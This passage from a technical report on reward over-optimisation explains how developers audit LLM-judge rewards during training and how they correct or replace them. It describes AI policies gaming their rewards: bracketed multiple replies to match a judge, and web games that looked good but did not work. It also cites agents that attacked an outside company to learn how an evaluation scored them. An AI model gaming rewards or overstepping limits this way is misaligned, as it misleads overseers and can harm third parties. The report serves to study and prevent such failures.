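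People did not judge these final answers either. The panel agreed with human experts on single criteria about as well as experts agree with each other, but this does not show that its overall preferences match theirs. LLM judges usually favour long answers, so their preference for the shorter originals is not an obvious sign of bias. The next step would be to have physicians judge a few hundred of the pairs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which proposes scoring each answer on a random part of its rubric, also relies on a stronger judge to measure the gap.

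### A dialogue judge that people had checked

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy to write the next line of an everyday conversation, and had people judge the result. An LLM judge compared each attempt with the person's original line, and scored how similar it was in meaning and how much of the information it kept.

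The researchers had checked these criteria against human ratings of 50 samples. Claude Opus 4.5's scores correlated with the human ratings at more than 0.5 on both criteria. The researchers dropped two other criteria, on which the correlations were only 0.34 and 0.35. Claude was too expensive to use in training, so they used another copy of the 3-billion-parameter model as the judge. Its scores correlated with Claude's at more than 0.5 on 100 samples, but the paper does not report their correlation with human ratings.

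Agreement between people and Claude, and between Claude and the small judge, is weak evidence that the small judge agrees with people. If both correlations are 0.5, the correlation between people and the small judge can be anything from −0.5 to 1. If the errors in the two comparisons are unrelated, it is 0.25. The sample is also small, since a correlation of 0.5 in 50 samples has a 95% interval of about 0.26 to 0.68.

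During training, the judge's scores rose to about 1.4 out of 2, or 1.8 when the policy reasoned before answering. Two annotators then compared 100 lines from each model with the real human lines, without knowing which were which.

| Training | Share of comparisons won against the real line |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 36.5% |
| Imitation of real conversations | 47.25% |
| Reasoning rewarded for making the real line more probable | 49.75% |
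| LLM judge, with or without reasoning | 0% |

The policies trained with the judge wrote long, overly polite replies that repeated earlier details. Some put several possible replies in brackets, presumably so that one would match. When the researchers filtered out the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, the policy learned others. These tricks worked less well on Claude, so a stronger judge might have done better. Even so, a policy that had won more than a third of comparisons before training won none afterwards, a drop too large to explain by having only two annotators.

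Exploits learned in one task may also affect behaviour outside it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a model that learns to exploit its rewards can go on to misbehave in other ways. In 2026, OpenAI and METR reported on agents that attacked an outside company during an evaluation, apparently in large part to find out how the evaluation scored them.

### Whether over-optimisation is manageable

Developers can probably keep over-optimisation under control. The curves of Gao and colleagues are fairly flat near the peak, so a developer need not stop at exactly the right moment. According to their formulas, stopping at half the peak's KL divergence loses only 9% of the possible gain in best-of-N and 5% in reinforcement learning. Stopping at twice the peak's divergence loses 17% and 8%.

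Better graders also help. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the stronger grader's scores closely tracked the panel's, and it did not wrongly give credit more often as training went on. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested showed no clear sign of the heavy tails that would make a KL penalty useless. Of the eight biases that Wang and colleagues added, the policy did not exploit two and took at least 300 steps to exploit three others.

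Some developers report success even on very subjective tasks. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion chatbot trained with one reward model for empathy and another for sounding human. The paper reports that training stayed stable and greatly improved the conversations. An early version of the second reward model scored replies without their context, and favoured ones that sounded human but made no sense in the conversation. Adding context to its training data, including deliberately mismatched conversations, reduced the problem. However, the claim of stability comes from the chatbot's developers, who also designed the main tests of its empathy.

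All of this depends on a measure of quality that the policy has not learned to exploit. Developers cannot rely on the reward to tell when to stop training. In the runs with GPT-4o mini, the training reward was highest at or near the final checkpoint, long after the panel's scores had peaked. A stronger model can serve as the independent measure, but Liu and colleagues show that it can fail in the same way as the judge used in training. The invented refusals fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, and were noticed only when people read the outputs.

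## Auditing and correcting a reward during training

A reward that matched human judgement before training may stop matching it as the policy changes. To notice this, a developer has to collect new human judgements during the run. It also helps to decide in advance which results would justify stopping, because poor agreement is easy to explain away when the reward is rising steadily.

### Before training

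The developer first writes down what people will judge in each domain, such as helpfulness for advice and correctness for factual questions, and keeps these scores separate. The same people should rate outputs throughout the run, since a change of raters can look like a change in the policy. Mixing some old outputs into each new batch shows whether the raters have become stricter or more lenient.

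Each domain also needs a minimum within-prompt agreement. People agree more about facts than about advice, so one figure for both would be unfair. If a rater sides with the majority view with probability $p$ and the reward does so with probability $q$, the reward matches a single rater's choice with probability

$$qp + (1-q)(1-p).$$

A developer might require $q$ to be at least 70%. By the formula of Wen, Lou and colleagues, a $q$ of 70% achieves about 59% of the possible improvement in best-of-N if the errors are random. If raters side with the majority 90% of the time on factual questions and 75% on advice, the reward must agree with at least 66% of their votes on factual questions and 60% on advice to meet the requirement.

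### At each checkpoint

At fixed intervals, say every 200 steps, the developer draws prompts from a reserved set and samples two answers to each from the current policy. People choose the better answer without seeing the reward or the training step. The reward's pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the answer they chose has the higher reward. People also compare an answer from the current policy with one from the starting policy, and the human score is the share of these comparisons that the current policy wins. The developer plots the human score, the average reward and the pairwise accuracy on one chart.

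| Average reward | Human score | Accuracy | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Steady | The reward is working | Continue |
| Rises | Level | Steady | The gains are too small for people to notice | Collect more labels, then consider stopping |
| Rises | Level | Falls | The policy is exploiting errors in the reward | Pause and read the disputed pairs |
| Rises | Falls | Any | Over-optimisation | Stop and return to an earlier checkpoint |

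Accuracy can also fall because the policy's answers have become more alike. To check this, the developer can have a second person judge some of the pairs. If the two raters also agree less often than before, the pairs have probably become harder to judge.

Developers can detect some problems with a reward during training without collecting new human labels. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured the rank correlation between several reward models' scores for a policy's outputs during reinforcement learning. The correlation fell, especially when the KL penalty was weak. A developer with two reward models can track the same measure, but a stable correlation is weak evidence that the reward is sound, because the models can share a bias. In another of the paper's experiments, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, from roughly 8% in the preference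 data, and all the reward models favoured the change. It therefore helps to track average answer length and the share of lists as well.

### How many judgements to collect

With 200 pairs and an accuracy of 70%, the 95% interval is $\pm 1.96\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 200}$, or about 6 points either way. This is enough to notice a collapse but not a gradual decline. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from $p_1$ to $p_2$, each checkpoint needs about

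$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

pairs. A fall from 70% to 60% takes about 350 pairs, a fall to 65% about 1,370, and a fall to 50% only 90. A developer who wants to detect the fall in each domain separately needs that many pairs per domain. A larger sample at the start saves work later. With 1,000 pairs from before training, each later checkpoint needs only about 225 to detect the fall to 60%.

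The formula assumes independent pairs. Four answers to one prompt make six pairs, but if the reward's errors on them correlate at 0.2, the six pairs provide only about as much information as three independent pairs. Labelling one pair from each of many prompts is better.

Repeated testing also produces false alarms. If each of eight checkpoints has a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing a significant fall, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 18%. The developer should confirm the fall on a fresh sample before abandoning an expensive run.

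### Correcting automated scores with a small human sample

An audit may also need an absolute figure, such as the share of answers that contain a false claim. An LLM judge can check thousands of answers but makes systematic mistakes, while people can check only a few hundred. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the basic formula:

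$$\hat\theta = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(X_j)}_{\text{judge's average on the large sample}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_i - f(X_i)\bigr)}_{\text{average correction on the human sample}}$$

Suppose the judge flags false claims in 8% of 5,000 answers. People check another 300 answers and find false claims in 45 (15%), while the judge flags 27 of the same 300 (9%). Adding the difference between these two rates to the judge's original 8% gives a corrected estimate of $8 + (15 - 9) = 14\%$. If the judge missed 21 of the 45 and wrongly flagged 3 others, the 95% interval is about ±3.2 points, compared with ±4.0 from the human labels alone.

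A refined version gives the judge's scores a weight that depends on how well they correlate with the human labels. With the best weight and a correlation of $\rho$, the combined sample is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2\,\frac{N}{N+n}}$$

human labels. In the example, 300 human labels would be worth about 390 if $\rho$ were 0.5, 560 if it were 0.7 and 1,270 if it were 0.9. In a simulation by Martinon and colleagues, 500 human labels and 1,000 automated ones were worth about 1,100 human labels at a correlation of 0.9, which matches the formula.

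Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests using a judge only if $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to help. He also warns against running significance tests on uncorrected judge scores. In his simulations, these tests produced too many false positives, and for many measures of agreement the risk was highest when the judge agreed almost perfectly with people. One likely reason is that a very consistent judge has little random noise, so even a small bias looks statistically significant. If a judge slightly favours long answers and the policy starts writing longer ones, an uncorrected test may show an improvement that people would not see.

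The human labels must come from the current checkpoint. If the judge missed only 2 percentage points of false answers before training, applying that old correction to the example would give 10% instead of 14%. The sample must also be large enough. Martinon and colleagues recommend at least 50 human labels for ordinary confidence intervals and a resampling method for smaller samples. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for samples below 15.

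Developers need fewer human labels if they choose carefully which answers people check. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) recommends collecting more human ratings where the judge's scores predict them poorly. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) shows that correcting each group of outputs separately can narrow the confidence interval considerably, which suits an audit with several domains. The method in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) sends people more of the items on which the model is unsure. To keep the estimate unbiased, the developer divides each correction by the probability that the item was selected, so an item with a 10% chance of selection counts five times as much as one with a 50% chance.

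Auditors also tend to look harder wherever they have just found a problem. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of these methods assume earlier results do not influence which outputs are selected. The simplest solution is to keep a random sample for the estimates and investigate suspicious outputs separately.

### Rewriting the judge's grade descriptions

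When a judge gives nearly every output a high score, the easiest fix is to make its anchors, the descriptions of what each grade means, more concrete. *CogEvol* (2026) reports on models that generate slides and interactive web pages for teaching. Under the old instructions, the judge gave 91% of pages from a 27-billion-parameter model full marks for scientific correctness. With the new anchors, it gave full marks to 3%, which left room to distinguish good pages from average ones.

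To check the change, the CogEvol team compared the reward with human ratings of 128 pages. The Spearman correlation rose from 0.71 to 0.75, but the reward still averaged 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the human ratings averaged 0.25. A developer who kept every page with a reward above 0.5 as training data would keep many that people considered poor.

The improvement in ranking is also uncertain. With 128 pages, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.75 runs from about 0.66 to 0.82. The team also used agreement with human ratings to choose among candidate instructions, which tends to inflate the measured agreement of the one chosen. The correlation pools eight prompts and two models of very different strength, whereas GRPO depends on how well the reward ranks pages from the same model for the same prompt. The sample has eight pages for each of the 16 combinations of prompt and model,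 so the team could have calculated the correlation within each combination.

New anchors take little time to write, but scores from before and after a change are not comparable, so the CogEvol team re-scores its baselines each time. The examples in a judge's instructions can also bias its verdicts. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge whose examples were mostly accepted answers exceeded the human consensus acceptance rate by 29.5 points on one dataset and 19.5 on another. Examples that were mostly rejected answers did not have the opposite effect. Using equal numbers of accepted and rejected answers removed the inflation, though the judge remained unreliable on individual answers.

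### Combining a program check with a judge

CogEvol's earlier reward scored pages from screenshots, and training produced games that looked good but did not work. The team added a program that operates each page's controls in a browser, and a gate that sets the whole reward to zero if nothing responds. Without the gate, an unresponsive page with perfect marks for everything else would still earn 0.75, because interactivity makes up a quarter of the weighted average.

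The team then retrained a 4-billion-parameter model from the same checkpoint on the same data. Its score on games rose by 5.8 points, whereas it had fallen by 12.1 under the old reward. That score comes from the reward itself, so the manual tests of the larger model are more independent evidence. Testers found 3 of 30 pages unusable after the change, compared with 6 of 24 before. The drop is encouraging, but the prompts differed between the two rounds, and a drop of this size could be chance.

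The gate set 18 of the 128 rated pages to zero. The human rater gave 13 of them some credit, but the average was 0.32 out of 5, so the human scores largely matched the gate's zeros. A gate can still reject good work that its program cannot test, such as a drag-and-drop exercise, and CogEvol leaves such controls out of the calculation. In the Mei Davis example, a gate should require the right database entry but not the exact string "41.64".

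### Retraining or replacing the reward model

Retraining the reward model on people's judgements of recent outputs targets the errors that the policy is currently exploiting. Razin and colleagues' experiment gives some support for this, since the reward model trained on the policy's own outputs ranked them best. However, they used labels from another reward model rather than from people, and they did not retrain any reward model partway through a run.

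Retraining a reward model takes many labels. Gao and colleagues' reward models needed at least 2,000 comparisons to be of any use, so a few hundred audit labels can at best adjust an existing model. The developer also needs to keep some labels out of the training data for testing, because a reward model will look accurate on pairs it was trained on. The retrained model will have new errors, so the next audit should come sooner than usual.

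If the reward fails in only one domain, the developer can replace it there. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a GPT-5 agent choose a reward model or write a checking program for each prompt. On RewardBench 2, the agent's choice of reward model was right 90.4% of the time, against 87.2% for the best single model and 87.4% for an ensemble. The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B on a mixture of tasks, though no people judged the trained models. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 60.5% before training. It fell to 11.3% with one fixed reward model and rose to 73.6% with the agent's rewards. A hand-designed system that checked the final number also lowered accuracy, to 42.4%, so the quality of the reward cannot explain the whole difference.

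### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

An ensemble scores each output with several reward models. The developer can average the scores, take the lowest, or subtract $\lambda$ times their variance from the average. For example, five models may all give one answer 0.6, while four of them give a second answer 0.9 and the fifth gives it 0.1. The second answer ranks higher on the average, 0.74 to 0.60, but lower on the lowest score. With the variance penalty, it ranks lower only if $\lambda$ is above about 1.4.

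Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula, $-\beta \log E[e^{-r/\beta}]$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. The formula gives the average score when $\beta$ is very large and the lowest score when $\beta$ is very small. In between, it is roughly the average minus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance.

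The reward models' scores need a common zero point before the developer compares them. Bradley–Terry training determines only the differences between a model's scores for answers to the same prompt. One model may therefore score every answer to a prompt 3 points higher than the others do, and its score would then never be the lowest. In GRPO, subtracting each model's average score over the group of answers to that prompt solves this.

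*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested ensembles of five reward models trained on data in which a quarter of the labels had been made wrong. In best-of-N sampling, two pessimistic ways of combining the models' scores prevented over-optimisation, but averaging the scores did not. In PPO, the pessimistic methods also needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. The paper measured over-optimisation against a larger reward model, not human judgement.

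Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic. Their ensembles improved results, but the members shared errors such as the preference for lists, and averaging cannot remove an error that every member makes. Ensembles worked better when the members were pretrained separately, which takes far more compute than fine-tuning the same base model five times. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one reward model with three output layers performed about as well as three separate models. The single model needs much less compute, but its output layers probably share many errors because they share the rest of the network.

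Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, instead train one reward model to estimate its own uncertainty and give uncertain scores less influence in GRPO. In their example, a good, brief answer scores 8 and a wordy one wrongly scores 20. The group average is 9, so the good answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and the wordy one +1.66. Giving the wordy answer's score less influence would correct this, provided the model estimates high uncertainty for that score. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that another precaution, keeping a policy close to its reference model during training on fixed data, can make the policy exploit the reward more in later online training.

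### Penalties for length and style

A length penalty helps only if the reward gives more credit for length than people do. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), correcting a judge for length on a set of human-rated summaries lowered its success at picking the best ones from 0.52 to 0.43, because people also rated longer summaries higher. The test covered only 20 articles, but the same problem can arise wherever people prefer longer answers.

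The developer can use the audit labels to set the size of the length penalty. They can estimate how much an extra 100 words raises the chance that people prefer an answer, and how much it raises the chance that the answer gets the higher reward, then penalise only the difference. Both estimates should compare answers to the same prompt, and the developer should repeat them for each domain.

### KL limits and early stopping

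Strengthening the KL penalty or stopping training earlier limits over-optimisation but does not correct the reward. The penalty also slows useful learning. In PPO, Coste and colleagues needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to prevent over-optimisation with a single reward model, which clearly reduced performance. A weight of 0.01 was enough with a pessimistic ensemble of reward models.

Stopping early needs no extra training, and returning to an earlier checkpoint is easy if the developer saved it. However, the checkpoint with the highest human score may have scored well partly by luck, so people should compare the best two or three again on new prompts before the developer chooses one.

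### A worked audit

All numbers in this example are invented. A developer uses GRPO to train an assistant on factual questions and requests for advice, with a rubric judge as the reward. The minimum accuracies are the 66% and 60% calculated earlier. At each checkpoint, people judge 350 pairs of current answers in each domain and compare 700 current answers with answers from the starting policy. The developer uses prediction-powered inference to estimate the share of factual answers that contain a false claim.

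| Step | Average reward | Wins against starting policy | Accuracy, advice | Accuracy, factual | Factual answers with a false claim | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 50% | 68% | 74% | 7% | 210 |
| 200 | 0.61 | 58% | 68% | 72% | 7% | 240 |
| 400 | 0.68 | 61% | 67% | 67% | 9% | 310 |
| 600 | 0.74 | 60% | 66% | 56% | 14% | 420 |

The reward is still rising, but the human score has levelled off. Each win rate has a margin of about 4 points, so the last three are indistinguishable. Accuracy is holding up on advice, but on factual questions it is 56%, with a margin of about 5 points, which is clearly below the minimum. Two raters agreed on 82% of the factual pairs at the start and 80% at step 600, so the pairs have not become much harder to judge.

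At the start of training, the reward and the raters ranked 91 factual pairs differently, and the reward scored the longer answer higher in 47 of them (52%). At step 600, they ranked 154 pairs differently, and the reward scored the longer answer higher in 108 (70%). On advice, however, people chose the longer answer 57% of the time, so a length penalty in both domains could do harm.

The developer should stop this run, even though people still prefer the policy to its starting version and the reward still works for advice. The last 200 steps brought no measurable gain, and the share of false answers has doubled since the start.

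The developer can test whether a repair is worthwhile without new labels, because people's choices between two answers do not depend on the reward. The developer uses half of the factual pairs from step 600 to adjust two candidate repairs and the other half to test them. A length penalty raises accuracy from 56% to 61%. A gate that gives zero to any answer in which a fact-checking judge finds a false claim raises it to 71%, with a margin of error of about 7 points.

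The developer resumes training from step 400, applying the gate only to factual questions, and schedules the next audit for 100 steps later. The fact-checking judge is the one from the earlier example, which missed 21 of 45 false answers, so the policy could learn to make false claims that the judge misses. If the next audit finds factual accuracy below 66% or false claims in more than 9% of factual answers, the developer will release the version from step 400. If the developer had no budget for another audit, releasing that version now would be better.
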